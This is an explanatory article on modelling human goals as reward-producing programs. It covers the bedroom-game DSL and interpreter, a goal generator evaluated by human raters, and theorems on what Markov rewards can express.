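# Human goals modeled as reward-producing programs

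## What does it mean to model a goal as a program?

A reward-producing program, or goal program, is symbolic code that reads a record of someone's behaviour and scores it against a goal. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) proposed these programs as a model of the goals people make up for themselves. The proposal belongs partly to cognitive science, which studies how people acquire goals, and partly to artificial intelligence, where someone usually has to write a goal down before a machine can pursue it.

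The usual way to write down a goal comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A reward function assigns a number to each step of the agent's experience, and the agent tries to maximize the total. In the standard form, called a Markov reward, the number depends only on the current state of the world and the action the agent takes in it. Typical goals in this tradition are reaching a location, winning a board game or putting a red cube on a blue one, and the final state is enough to tell whether the agent succeeded.

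People often set themselves unusual goals. Davidson and colleagues use the example of Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of one supermarket's car park. A photograph of his car in a space shows almost nothing about his progress, which depends on the spaces he has already parked in. *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning* (Davidson and Gureckis, 2024) had already argued that "maximise future reward" is too limited a definition of a goal, both for people who specify goals to machines and for agents that set their own tasks.

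Format also matters for value learning, in which a machine learns what people want from evidence such as their behaviour. One established approach is inverse reinforcement learning. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) describes its classical methods as looking for the rewards that would explain an expert's behaviour. A method can only find goals that its format can express, so one that searches among Markov rewards cannot find "every space in the car park" unless the description of the state already includes a list of used spaces.

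### Ninety-eight games in a simulated bedroom

To find out what a better format would have to cover, the researchers needed goals that people had actually invented. Davidson, Gureckis and Lake (2022) started the project in *Creativity, Compositionality, and Common Sense in Human Goal Generation* by placing adults in a virtual model of a child's bedroom and asking each to invent a game. Participants used a web browser to enter the room, which ran in AI2-THOR, a simulator of 3D household scenes. They could walk around, crouch, pick up and throw objects, open drawers, and switch lights on and off. The room had three versions with different numbers of toys.

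Each participant explored the room until they thought of a game, then typed a description into separate boxes for setup (optional), gameplay and scoring. They could then play the game and revise it. The game had to be for one player, use only the space and objects in the room, and include a scoring system. The researchers argue that requiring a scoring system doesn't rule out any goals, because anyone can score a goal by awarding a point for achieving it.

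The team contacted 192 people through Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies, and 114 finished. Another 12 were paid after technical trouble. The team dropped eight games that broke the rules, six duplicates, six that were unclear or underspecified, and two that were too complicated to model (one was about the game's own controls). It also lost several more participants' data to technical faults. That left 98 games. The software logged what people did as 382 traces, which are sequences of states and actions. A new trace began with each phase of the experiment and each reset of the room.

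Davidson and colleagues reasonably left out games that would have needed too much subjective interpretation to translate into code. The 98 games they kept already lent themselves to code, so being able to program them is only weak evidence about human goals in general.

### A small language for games

Davidson and colleagues wrote each game by hand as a program in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language built for one purpose. They were inspired by "language of thought" models in cognitive science, which treat knowledge as programs and learning as a search for the right program. They thought it unlikely that their DSL's primitives would perfectly match the ones people use when they reason about goals.

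The grammar started from PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which AI researchers use to state planning problems. The team first tried to write the games directly in PDDL, but some elements had no equivalent, so they extended the language, alternating between translating games and revising the grammar. A planning problem must state its end condition and may add "preferences" about how the planner gets there. The emphasis in the games was the opposite. Their important content was how to play and how to keep score, and fewer than half of the participants gave an exact end condition.

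A program in the finished DSL has two mandatory sections, gameplay preferences and scoring rules. The preferences describe things for the player to do. The term comes from PDDL and doesn't refer to what players like. Two more sections are optional. Setup specifies how to arrange the room before play and whether each arrangement must last or may change. For example, a bin placed on the bed has to stay there, but balls lined up on the desk can move so that the player can throw them. Terminal conditions end the game after a certain time, score or number of successes. Without them, the game lasts until the player stops.

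Inside a gameplay preference the basic units are predicates, tests that come out true or false in a single state. `agent_holds` is true when the player is holding a given object, `in_motion` when the object is moving, and `on`, `in` and `touch` mean roughly what they mean in English. Temporal operators then fix when the predicates have to be true:

- `once` needs its condition in a single state.
- `hold` needs its condition in every state between the match before it and the match after it.
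- `then` strings such conditions together in order, with no unexplained states in between.
- `at-end` looks only at the last state of the game, which suits building and tidying games.

The operator `hold-while` is a variant of `hold` for things that must happen along the way, such as a ball touching a wall mid-flight. All these operators correspond to expressions in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements like "this stays true until that happens".

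### Reading one gameplay preference

*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the 2025 article, includes a gameplay preference named `throwInBin`, which reads line by line as follows.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(preference throwInBin` | Gives the gameplay preference a name, so that the scoring rules can refer to it |
| `(exists (?b - ball ?h - hexagonal_bin)` | There is some ball, `?b`, and some hexagonal bin, `?h`, for which the rest is true |
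| `(then` | The next three conditions must follow one another without a gap |
| `(once (and (on rug agent) (agent_holds ?b)))` | In one state, the player is on the rug and holding the ball |
| `(hold (and (not (agent_holds ?b)) (in_motion ?b)))` | From then on the player is not holding the ball and the ball is moving |
| `(once (and (not (in_motion ?b)) (in ?h ?b)))` | In one state, the ball is at rest inside the bin |

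The location comes first in the arguments, which can confuse readers. For example, `(on rug agent)` means the agent is on the rug, and `(in ?h ?b)` means the ball is in the bin.

Now take an invented trace of seven states.

| State | On rug? | Holding ball? | Ball moving? | Ball in bin? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | no | No match, since the player is off the rug |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | no | Opening condition true |
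| 3 | yes | yes | no | no | Still true, and the match starts here |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | no | In flight |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | no | In flight |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | yes | In the bin but still rolling |
| 7 | yes | no | no | yes | Complete: one success |

The match runs from state 3 to state 7. State 2 also passes the opening test, but the `hold` condition has to begin in the next state, and in state 3 the player has not let go yet. Likewise, a player who picks up the ball on the rug but steps off before throwing gets nothing, because the last state with the ball in hand is off the rug. A throw also fails if the ball stops on the floor.

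The program checks a sequence of states because, as Davidson and colleagues explain, state 7 alone shows a ball in a bin but not whether the player threw it or placed it there, or how far it travelled. The sequence provides that information, but less of it than the name `throwInBin` suggests. The code has no condition for throwing, so it also counts a ball that the player drops from the edge of the rug into a bin just below, since that ball leaves the hand, moves and comes to rest. The DSL also sets no minimum number of states that `hold` must cover. Taken literally, the program would therefore count a ball that went from the hand to rest in the bin between two consecutive recorded states, with no flight at all.

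### From program to score

*Syntax* is the form of an expression, and *semantics* is what the expression means. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) applies this distinction from linguistics and logic to goal representations in general. For a goal program, the grammar supplies the syntax, and the semantics comes from an interpreter, software that runs the program on a trace.

Davidson and colleagues modelled their interpreter on the reward machine, an idea from Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that tracks progress through a task and emits reward at the right points. For `throwInBin` it needs only three states, which could be labelled "waiting", "ready" and "in flight". The machine moves from waiting to ready when the player is on the rug with the ball in hand. Releasing the ball moves it to in flight, where it stays while the ball keeps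 moving. When the ball comes to rest, the machine returns to waiting, and it records a success if the ball landed in the bin. The machine's state thus holds a small memory of the past, which a Markov reward based only on the current game state lacks. The full interpreter tracks the setup, every gameplay preference and the terminal conditions in this way, then calculates the reward from the scoring rules.

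Those rules matter as much as the throw itself. Suppose a red ball lands in the bin three times and a blue ball once, and the room has one bin. The same trace and the same gameplay preference give three different scores:

| Scoring rule | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `(count throwInBin)` | Every separate success | 4 |
| `(count-once-per-objects throwInBin)` | Each distinct combination of ball and bin | 2 |
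| `(count-once throwInBin)` | Whether it happened at all | 1 |

The middle rule counts different combinations of all the objects named in the gameplay preference, so the score would be 3 if one of the red ball's landings had been in a second bin. A sensible player would also behave differently under each rule. Counting by event rewards fetching the easiest ball again and again, while counting by object rewards working through all the balls. Wild's car park needs counting by object, with parking spaces in place of balls. Under `count-once`, the player may as well stop after one success. Other operators count overlapping successes or successes in different positions, or add up a measured quantity such as the distance of each throw. Ordinary arithmetic then combines the counts into a final score.

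The interpreter does not implement a few rare predicates, and where the team had to choose, it preferred to miss a real event rather than count one that did not happen. The vocabulary is also specific to this bedroom, and Davidson and colleagues expect that other domains would need changes to the language. *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) has since applied the approach to a different setting.

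### What people reuse and what they invent

Writing the games as code let Davidson and colleagues count their parts, which would be laborious with English descriptions. They treated each temporal operator and the condition inside it as one structure, ignoring which objects it mentioned, so "the agent holds a block" and "the agent holds a ball" counted as the same structure. They found 126 distinct structures. The five most common account for 47.5% of all occurrences, and the top three are enough to build a simple ball-into-bin throw. The most common, with 62 occurrences, is the flight condition from `throwInBin`. Half of the structures (63) appear only once, and together they make up about 12% of occurrences. Most games therefore consist largely of common structures, with an occasional unusual one.

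One unusual game is throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. Davidson and colleagues found only two identical games among the 98, although nobody had asked or paid the participants to be original.

Participants chose objects in line with everyday physics. They threw balls and stacked blocks. A few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls or asked players to throw the laptop or the chair. One person specified that the large beach ball should land *on* the bin, since it does not fit inside. The simulator does not force these choices, because it lets players pick up, drop or throw any handheld object. Participants also built their games around the objects available. Only 23% of the games invented in the medium-sized version of the room were playable in the sparsest one, even though all three versions shared the furniture and many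 of the movable objects.

The reuse is less clear evidence about minds than it appears from the percentages. Each participant contributed one game, so the figures show that different people used the same parts, but not that any one person recombines them from game to game, a limit that Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. Throwing may also be common because it is one of the few lively things a player can do in this room; 75 of the 98 games were throwing games by the 2022 count. The participants wrote in English, and the researchers translated their descriptions into a language they had designed around these games. They wrote the same `hold` clause each time somebody described a throw, so some of the regularity must come from the translation. The pattern of balls and blocks is less affected by this, since participants mostly named the objects themselves.

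### Do the programs match what the players meant?

Everything above depends on the hand translation, so Davidson and colleagues tested it against behaviour. Participants had tried to play their own games. If a program captures a game, its creator's traces should satisfy it. The team ran the interpreter on every participant's traces with all 98 programs, which contain 249 components (setup conditions or gameplay preferences) in total.

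Of the 249 components, 226 were satisfied by at least one participant. The researchers judged 11 of the other 23 to be very hard but achievable, and the remaining 12 relied on conditions that the interpreter did not cover. In their own games, 86 of the 98 participants satisfied at least one component, and 56 satisfied all of them. The failures showed no clear pattern by type of game or length of program.

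These numbers may make the programs look worse than they are. Nobody paid the participants to play well, some probably tried and missed, and the interpreter errs on the side of missing things. The 226 still show that nearly all of the components describe something a person can do in the room, which rules out gross mistakes in the translation.

The check is much weaker evidence that a program captures what its author meant. Every trace that satisfies `throwInBin` would still satisfy it with the rug removed, so a translation that drops a condition can never do worse on this test. A natural control would compare how often people satisfy their own program with how often they satisfy a stranger's. The team ran the traces on all the programs but did not report that comparison. Many of the games involve throwing balls, so a fair number of strangers would presumably pass. The evidence is also not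 fully independent of the translations, because Davidson and colleagues had used replays of the participants' play to work out what unclear descriptions meant.

The check covers only setup conditions and gameplay preferences, not scoring rules, so its result would be the same whether a participant meant 4, 2 or 1 in the example of the two balls. One game in the 2022 paper shows how a program's scoring can differ from the participant's rule. The participant awarded a point for each dodgeball in the bin and took one away "every 5 throws", while the program subtracts the number of throws divided by five. After seven throws and four hits, ordinary division gives 2.6 points, but most people who read the English rule would say 3. In another game, the participant asked for throws from a distance of one metre, and the program requires the distance to *equal* one, though "at least a metre" is just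 as natural a reading.

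## Can a model invent goals that people rate like human ones?

Once they had 98 games in code, Davidson and colleagues set out to generate new ones. Random programs would not work because the grammar allows a lot of nonsense, such as checking whether a bin is inside a ball. Their model, the Goal Program Generator, therefore combines a fitness function, which estimates how human-like a program is, with a search for many different programs with high fitness. *Generating Human-like Goals by Synthesizing Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2023) described a workshop version of the model that already had both parts.

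### A score for human-likeness

The fitness function is a weighted sum:

$$f(g) = \theta \cdot \varphi(g)$$

Here $g$ is a game, $\varphi(g)$ is a list of 89 features, each a number between 0 and 1 that describes the game's program, and $\theta$ is a list of 89 weights. The score is the sum of each feature times its weight. Some features measure the size and depth of the syntax tree, which shows how the program's expressions are nested. Others detect faults, such as a variable that is defined but never used. Five features come from an n-gram model, a simple statistical model of which pieces of code tend to follow one another in the human games. Two more use the recorded play to measure the proportion of a program's conditions that at least one participant brought about.

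To learn the weights, the team needed bad games to contrast with the human ones. It made each one by picking a random point in a human game's syntax tree, deleting everything from there down, and regrowing the branch with random code that the grammar allows. The result is usually valid code with something out of place. Doing this 1,024 times for each of the 98 games gave 100,352 corrupted copies.

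Training then adjusted the weights to reduce a softmax loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{f(g^+)}}{e^{f(g^+)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f(g_k^-)}}$$

The human game is $g^+$, and the $g_k^-$ are $K$ corrupted games, with $K$ = 1,024 in the final version. The fraction is the human game's share of the total, so the loss approaches zero as that share approaches one. If all 1,025 games have the same score, the loss is log 1,025, or about 6.9. If the human game leads every corrupted one by 5 points, the loss falls to about 2.1, and with a lead of 10 it is about 0.05. Increasing the lead further would barely reduce the loss, so training concentrates on the corrupted games that still score close to the human one. Only differences in score affect the loss, so a fitness of 36 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other games.

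The two largest weights were on the n-gram scores for the whole program and for its gameplay preferences. The third largest was on the share of conditions that someone had achieved in play. The next largest were on the n-gram score for the setup, on the use of every variable and gameplay preference that the program defines, on the n-gram score for the scoring rules, and on having little or no setup. One of the most negative weights was on gameplay preferences whose successive steps involve unrelated objects, such as holding a ball, then having a block on the desk, then having a bin upside down.

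"Human-like" therefore largely means "written like the 98 programs", so the function may reward the researchers' coding habits as well as the participants' ideas. The researchers also chose the features by hand over several rounds, adding some when a flawed game scored well and dropping those that received little weight.

### Two thousand kinds of game

A search that only maximized fitness would probably return the same sort of game over and over. The team instead used MAP-Elites, a "quality-diversity" algorithm, which looks for the best solution of each type. *AI-GAs* (2019) gives the example of designing robots for walking speed while sorting them by height and weight, which would return the fastest tall, skinny robot, the fastest tall, fat robot, and so on.

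For games, the types are 2,000 cells in an archive. A game's cell depends on whether it has a setup, how many gameplay preferences it has (up to four), and which of nine exemplars (`throwInBin` is one) those preferences resemble. Davidson and colleagues first tried to measure resemblance by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one piece of code into another. They dropped it because the search could easily exploit it by producing preferences that meant much the same thing in very different code. The final version compares the groups of predicates and categories of object that each preference uses.

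The search works as follows:

1. Generate 1,024 random programs from the grammar and place at most 128 of them in the archive, fittest first.
2. Pick a game from the archive at random and alter it. A mutation regrows, inserts or deletes part of the program, and a crossover swaps branches with another game.
3. Compute the new game's fitness and its cell.
4. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it is fitter than the game already there.

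Steps 2 to 4 repeat about 6.1 million times. A second copy of the archive holds games that fail a basic coherence check, so the search can develop flawed programs into better ones. Only games that pass the check count as output.

The archive starts without any human games. They still influence the search, because they shaped the fitness function, supplied the exemplars and determined how often the random programs use each grammar rule. Human games fall in only 47 of the archive's 2,000 cells. Davidson and colleagues call the generated games in those cells matched, and the games in the other 1,953 unmatched.

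The search filled every cell. Of the 2,000 generated games, 1,889 had higher fitness than the least fit human game, and exactly 1,000 beat the median human game. This is good evidence that the search works, but not that the games are human-like, because fitness is what the search was maximizing.

The games vary in quality. One matched game gives the player 30 seconds to land dodgeballs on the top shelf. In another, the player stacks three blocks on top of a taller one and earns 1.4 points per stack, a number few people would choose. An unmatched game awards 40 points for each dodgeball in the bin, multiplied by the number of credit cards or CDs also in the bin. A few games have scoring rules that penalize players for doing what they are supposed to do.

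### Removing parts of the model

Davidson and colleagues tested what each part contributes by removing it and running the search again. They measured, among other things, how many of the 2,000 games consist entirely of components that someone had satisfied in the recorded play, intentionally or not.

| Version of the model | Games with every component satisfied in play |
|---|---|
| Full model | 1,515 (75.8%) |
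| Without the features that check whether parts of a game belong together | 1,224 (61.2%) |
| Without the two features based on recorded play | 584 (29.2%) |

Removing the two features in the last row caused the biggest drop, but a drop was almost certain because those features reward agreement with the same traces that the test uses. The middle row is more informative because the coherence features don't use the traces.

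The team also tested the search without some of its methods for altering programs. Removing the custom operators slightly raised average fitness, but the resulting games overlapped less with what participants had done in the room. Removing crossover as well made fitness fall drastically, so recombining parts of programs clearly helps this search. This doesn't show whether people invent games that way. Davidson and colleagues say their framework depends on scoring goal programs with a learned function, and much less on any particular search algorithm.

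The baseline was 6,144,000 programs drawn straight from the grammar, as many as the full search considers. These filled only 251 cells, and their mean fitness was 15.05, compared with 36.26 for the full model. Only 11 of the programs passed the coherence check.

The last test checked whether the final fitness function had simply memorized the 98 human games it was trained on. The team trained another version on 78 of the games and held out the other 20. Mean fitness was 36.58 for the training games and 36.55 for the held-out games. The negligible gap is reassuring, but the researchers kept the 89 features they had already chosen, so the held-out games were not entirely new to the procedure.

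A search guided by this second function produced games that scored slightly higher on the original function than the full model's own games did (36.44 against 36.26). This surprised Davidson and colleagues, who suggest that it was partly chance, or that a smaller training set pushed the function further towards the most common type of game. In the journal article, they mention possible overfitting as a limitation.

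### What a hundred raters thought

These results rely on the model's own score or on old recordings, so the team also asked 100 people to rate 30 human, 30 matched and 30 unmatched games. Each rater judged three human games, the three matched games from the same cells and three unmatched games, in random order and without knowing each game's category. For each game, raters saw pictures of the room and a description of the game, explained the game in their own words, and answered seven questions on five-point scales. The analysis covers 892 evaluations.

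The averages below come from the preprint and the differences from the journal article.

| Question | Human | Matched | Unmatched | Human minus matched | Matched minus unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 | −0.00 ± 0.33 | 1.04 ± 0.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 | 0.14 ± 0.27 | 0.88 ± 0.27 |
| Fun to watch | 2.39 | 2.31 | 2.02 | 0.14 ± 0.25 | 0.76 ± 0.26 |
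| Helpful for learning the environment | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.84 | 0.02 ± 0.16 | 0.24 ± 0.17 |
| Difficult | 2.58 | 2.66 | 2.68 | −0.20 ± 0.36 | 0.01 ± 0.36 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 | 0.23 ± 0.31 | 0.26 ± 0.31 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 | 0.20 ± 0.27 | 1.20 ± 0.28 |

The differences, shown with their standard errors, come from a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for some raters being more generous than others and some games being more appealing than the rest of their category. The differences are in units of an underlying continuous score, so a difference of 1.20 isn't 1.20 points on the five-point scale.

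Human and matched games did not differ significantly on any measure. Unmatched games did significantly worse than either on understandability, both kinds of fun, and human-likeness. Human games scored 1.40 ± 0.28 higher than unmatched games on human-likeness, but even they averaged 2.81, a little below the scale point labelled "moderately human-like".

The ratings were also the first outside test of the fitness function. People rated games with higher fitness as easier to understand, more fun to play and more human-like, but also as less difficult, less creative and slightly less helpful for learning the environment. Davidson and colleagues interpret the negative results as "mode seeking", meaning that the function gives its highest scores to the most typical games, which in this collection are simple throwing games. Among the unmatched games alone, fitness still predicted understandability,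 fun and human-likeness, so the function has some use in parts of the archive with no human game. The negative link with creativity was not significant among these games.

### Is "indistinguishable" the right word?

The journal article's abstract describes the matched games as "indistinguishable from human-created games", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Finding no significant difference does not establish that two things are equal, and the uncertainty here is large. The estimated difference in human-likeness is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.27, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.34 to 0.74. The upper end is more than half the difference between human and unmatched games. To argue for equality, the researchers could have decided in advance what size of difference would be negligible and then tested whether the true difference was smaller. They could also have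 shown raters a human game and a generated one side by side and asked which was which.

When Davidson and colleagues held fitness constant in a second analysis, the difference in human-likeness between human and matched games grew to 0.61, though the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). This may mean that human games have some quality that raters recognize but the fitness function doesn't capture, and that matched games partly make up for lacking it with high fitness.

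The raters also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was 0.15 for human-likeness and at most 0.23 for any question. Such noisy ratings make small differences hard to detect. But they still distinguished the unmatched games from the others, so a large gap between human and matched games would probably have shown up.

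Raters never read a participant's own words. Software turned each program into stilted English, which the language model GPT-4 then rewrote in two stages. The team treated human and generated games alike, which was fair, and raters could hardly have read the code. But the rewriting removed any clue in the phrasing and may have made odd programs sound more natural. It may also have hurt some human games. Davidson and colleagues examined the four human games that fell furthest below their predicted human-likeness and suspect that poor descriptions were the reason for two of them, both building games.

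They also dropped ten unmatched games after collecting the ratings, because those games had much lower fitness than the others. This doesn't affect the comparison between human and matched games, but it probably makes the unmatched games look better, since games with low fitness tend to get low ratings.

The more serious limit is where the matched games come from. Each one shares a cell with a human game, so it has the same number of gameplay preferences, of the same broad kinds. People had, in effect, already chosen the outline, and the generator filled it in. Such cells make up 2.35% of the archive. In the rest, where the generator also had to come up with a combination that no participant had used, ratings dropped. (The 30 unmatched games in the study are a tiny sample of 1,953, so how far they dropped across the whole archive is uncertain.)

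The evidence suggests that the generator produces new games, and that the matched games did not do well simply by being near-copies of human ones. For each human game and its matched partner, the team found every trace that satisfied at least part of either game, then calculated what share satisfied part of both. Identical games would score 1. The average was 0.35 and the median 0.18, and only 7 of the 30 pairs shared more than half of their traces. For instance, the dodgeball game with the top shelf shares its cell with a human game about bouncing a ball off a wall and catching it. Raters found no clear difference between the matched games and the human ones, which is a good result for a model with 98 examples to learn from. But the result is narrower than "indistinguishable" suggests, because it only covers games of the same general kinds as the human ones.

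### Goals for agents that choose their own

Davidson and colleagues hope the generator will eventually help artificial agents set their own goals, an ability researchers call autotelic. The 2023 workshop paper already named "self-directed agents with human-like goals" as the aim. Graham Todd told Panelo, a reporter for New York University's student newspaper, that a system like a person is "able to decide for itself what it wants to do".

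Existing autotelic agents mostly choose among simple goals, such as putting an object in a certain position or following a short instruction. Davidson and colleagues expect richer goals to help. An agent that pursues complex and varied goals may learn a more flexible picture of its environment, and one that can build new goals out of familiar parts may explore more effectively. They did not train an agent on the generated games, so they did not test either idea. In *Modeling Goal Selection with Program Synthesis*, Byers, Zhao and Niv study the related problem of which goal to pick. They also generate programs, and use them as a human-like starting point so that choosing well among many possible goals takes less effort.

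The ratings suggest that the current fitness function would be a poor guide for a learning agent. It favours games that people consider easy, uncreative and slightly less useful for getting to know the room, but a learning agent needs challenging goals. Davidson and colleagues propose adding terms such as novelty, information gain or learning progress to the function, and comparing how agents behave when pursuing the resulting goals.

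## What can a goal program express that a reward function cannot?

An agent pursuing one of these games would get a number from the interpreter, just as other reinforcement-learning agents get one from a reward function. The program may still be worth having for two reasons. Some goals may have no Markov reward, and programs may be a better way to represent even the goals that do. Researchers have proved versions of the first claim, but the second rests mostly on argument.

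### Scoring a throw without a memory

Suppose one player throws a ball from the rug and stays there, while another throws from beside the bed and steps onto the rug while the ball is in the air. Both throws end in the same state, with the player on the rug and the ball at rest in the bin, but only the first player has satisfied `throwInBin`. A reward that depends only on the final state must be the same for both.

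Having the reward function also give points when the player lets go doesn't help. A throw can be simplified to two moments, release and landing, with reward $a$ for a release on the rug, $b$ for a release anywhere else, $c$ for a landing in the bin and $d$ for a landing on the floor.

| Throw | Total reward | Score under `throwInBin` |
|---|---|---|
| From the rug, into the bin | $a + c$ | 1 |
| From the rug, onto the floor | $a + d$ | 0 |
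| From elsewhere, into the bin | $b + c$ | 0 |
| From elsewhere, onto the floor | $b + d$ | 0 |

Adding the top and bottom rows gives $a + b + c + d = 1$. Adding the middle rows gives $a + b + c + d = 0$. No four numbers can do both. (A reward function could escape by predicting at the moment of release whether the ball will land in the bin, but then it would have to contain a model of the ball's flight.)

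The usual solution is to add the reward machine's state to the state of the room. The rule then gives one point whenever the machine is "in flight" and the ball comes to rest in the bin. The player who threw from beside the bed scores nothing, because the machine is still "waiting". The reward is Markov again, because everything it depends on is now part of the current state.

This takes three extra states for `throwInBin`. Other goals need far more memory. In a car park with 100 spaces, the list of used spaces has $2^{100}$ possible values, about $10^{30}$, although the goal takes only a line or two of code.

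### What the theorems establish

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in general. In its setup, a designer, Alice, must use a reward function to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob. In one version, the task is a set of acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A reward function expresses the task if every acceptable policy earns the same total reward and every other policy earns less.

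A Markov reward cannot express "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. If all four are optimal, then every direction is optimal in every square, so going right in one square and up in the next is optimal too. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) generalizes this by showing that under a Markov reward, each state has its own set of best actions, and any policy that uses only those actions is optimal. This also means that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

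Abel and colleagues proved that such failures exist for sets of policies, rankings of policies and rankings of trajectories. (*The syntax and semantics of goals*, by David Abel and Mark Ho, restates the result for sets as holding in any finite environment. That is too strong, since with one state and two actions a reward can express every possible set.) They also drew random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible. A larger share was inexpressible when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The failures are therefore not confined to contrived cases, but a random set of policies is not much like a task anyone would want done, so the experiment is little evidence of how often rewards fail to express real goals.

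The same paper gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or determines that none exists, but the algorithm needs a full model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. The paper also proves that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them.

A single acceptable policy is much easier to express with a reward function. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a trivial solution for any deterministic policy without memory, which is to reward the action the policy would take with +1 and any other action with −1. But whoever writes that reward must already know the right action in every state, so the agent has nothing left to work out.

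Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, approached the problem from the other side and asked what a goal must be like for a reward to suffice. The reward hypothesis, due to Richard Sutton, is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected total of a single reward signal. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between histories, including gambles over histories. They start from the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

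- **Completeness:** for any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** preferences do not go round in circles.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if one option lies between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as it.

A goal that satisfies all four has a utility function $u$ that assigns a number to each history. The reward for a new experience $t$ after history $h$ can then be the change in utility, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. For an agent that wants the highest expected score from a goal program, $u$ is the score, and the reward at each step is the points gained or lost at that step. But this reward may depend on the entire history.

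A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, it means that putting the same experience $t$ in front of two histories $A$ and $B$ multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

The factor $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1 and can depend on $t$, but not on $A$ or $B$. Bowling and colleagues proved that a goal has a Markov reward of this kind exactly when it satisfies all five axioms.

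`throwInBin` violates the fifth. Let $A$ and $B$ be histories in which a ball flies through the air, coming to rest in the bin in $A$ and on the floor in $B$. Neither history includes a player on the rug with the ball in hand, so both score 0. Let $t$ be that missing opening. Adding $t$ to the start of each history raises $A$'s score to 1 but leaves $B$'s at 0, so the equation becomes $1 = \gamma(t) \times 0$, which no factor can satisfy. Recording the reward machine's state fixes this. The label "in flight" then shows that the throw began on the rug, so $A$ scores 1 with or without $t$, and a factor of 1 satisfies the equation.

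A goal program is a reward function over whole histories, written as code. It can therefore express more than a Markov reward over the state of the room, but no more than reward functions over histories in general.

A goal program also inherits some of the limits of reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that stating goals as reward rules out values that cannot be compared or measured on a common scale. A program that returns one number rules them out too. Constraints on averages are also hard to express. Suppose a taxi should be as quick as possible while using at most 10 units of energy per trip on average, and its fast, medium and slow routes use 15, 10 and 5 units. Medium is better than fast, because fast breaks the limit. But alternating fast with slow averages exactly 10 units and is quicker than alternating medium with slow, so the preference reverses, which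 violates the independence axiom. A program that scores each trip separately cannot express this constraint if the agent maximizes the expected score. A program that reads a record of many trips could at least calculate the average.

A reward function can also return several numbers instead of one. Miura (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies has a multidimensional Markov reward that characterizes it. Bowling and colleagues note that this extra power comes from giving up at least one of the axioms.

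### Is a program a better form?

Since a large enough state makes `throwInBin` Markov, the stronger case for programs may be practical. Davidson and Gureckis, in *Goals in RL*, a set of slides on the same theme as their 2024 paper, list four things a goal representation should offer:

- **Abstraction**, so that a goal can refer to "a ball" instead of one particular ball, or be as general as "act safely".
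- **Temporal extension**, so that it can cover what happens over time.
- **Compositionality**, so that parts of old goals can make new ones.
- **Grounding**, a connection to what the agent can observe.

They argue that reward functions "compose mathematically, not semantically". Adding a reward for reaching the bin to a reward for staying off the rug produces a trade-off, in which enough of one makes up for failing at the other. A program can instead require both with `and`. The contrast is not absolute, though. Abel and Ho cite work by Tasse and colleagues that combines ordinary rewards with "and", "or" and "not" under a few assumptions.

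The weak point of programs is grounding, or connecting their terms to what is perceived. The simulated bedroom avoids this problem because the simulator supplies exact facts about which objects are touching, moving or inside one another. A robot would have to work out from its cameras whether the ball was in the bin, and a mistake would make the score wrong however good the program was. Davidson and Gureckis acknowledge that programs and language are harder to ground, despite their advantages. An image of the desired outcome is easier to compare with camera input, but it is a poor way to state a general rule.

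Abel and Ho's distinction between form and meaning helps to separate the two claims about programs. They define a goal's meaning as the preference over behaviour that it stands for, and different forms can share a meaning. On this account, the generated game that awards 1.4 points per stack of blocks has the same goal as one that awards one point per stack, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves all the preferences unchanged.

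Their table of goal languages covers both sides of the distinction. Three of its rows are enough for a comparison:

| Goal language | What the form makes easier | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Dynamic programming | The baseline |
| Temporal logic | Dynamic programming, logical combination | More than Markov reward, including patterns over time |
| Reward programs | "Diverse" | More than Markov reward, including time and, presumably, anything computable |

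Markov rewards are popular largely because they allow dynamic programming, a family of methods that find good behaviour efficiently by working out the value of each state from the values of the states that follow. These methods aren't guaranteed to work with an arbitrary program, so the extra expressive power may make a goal harder to pursue. The table describes programs in general, and the language for the bedroom games is much more limited.

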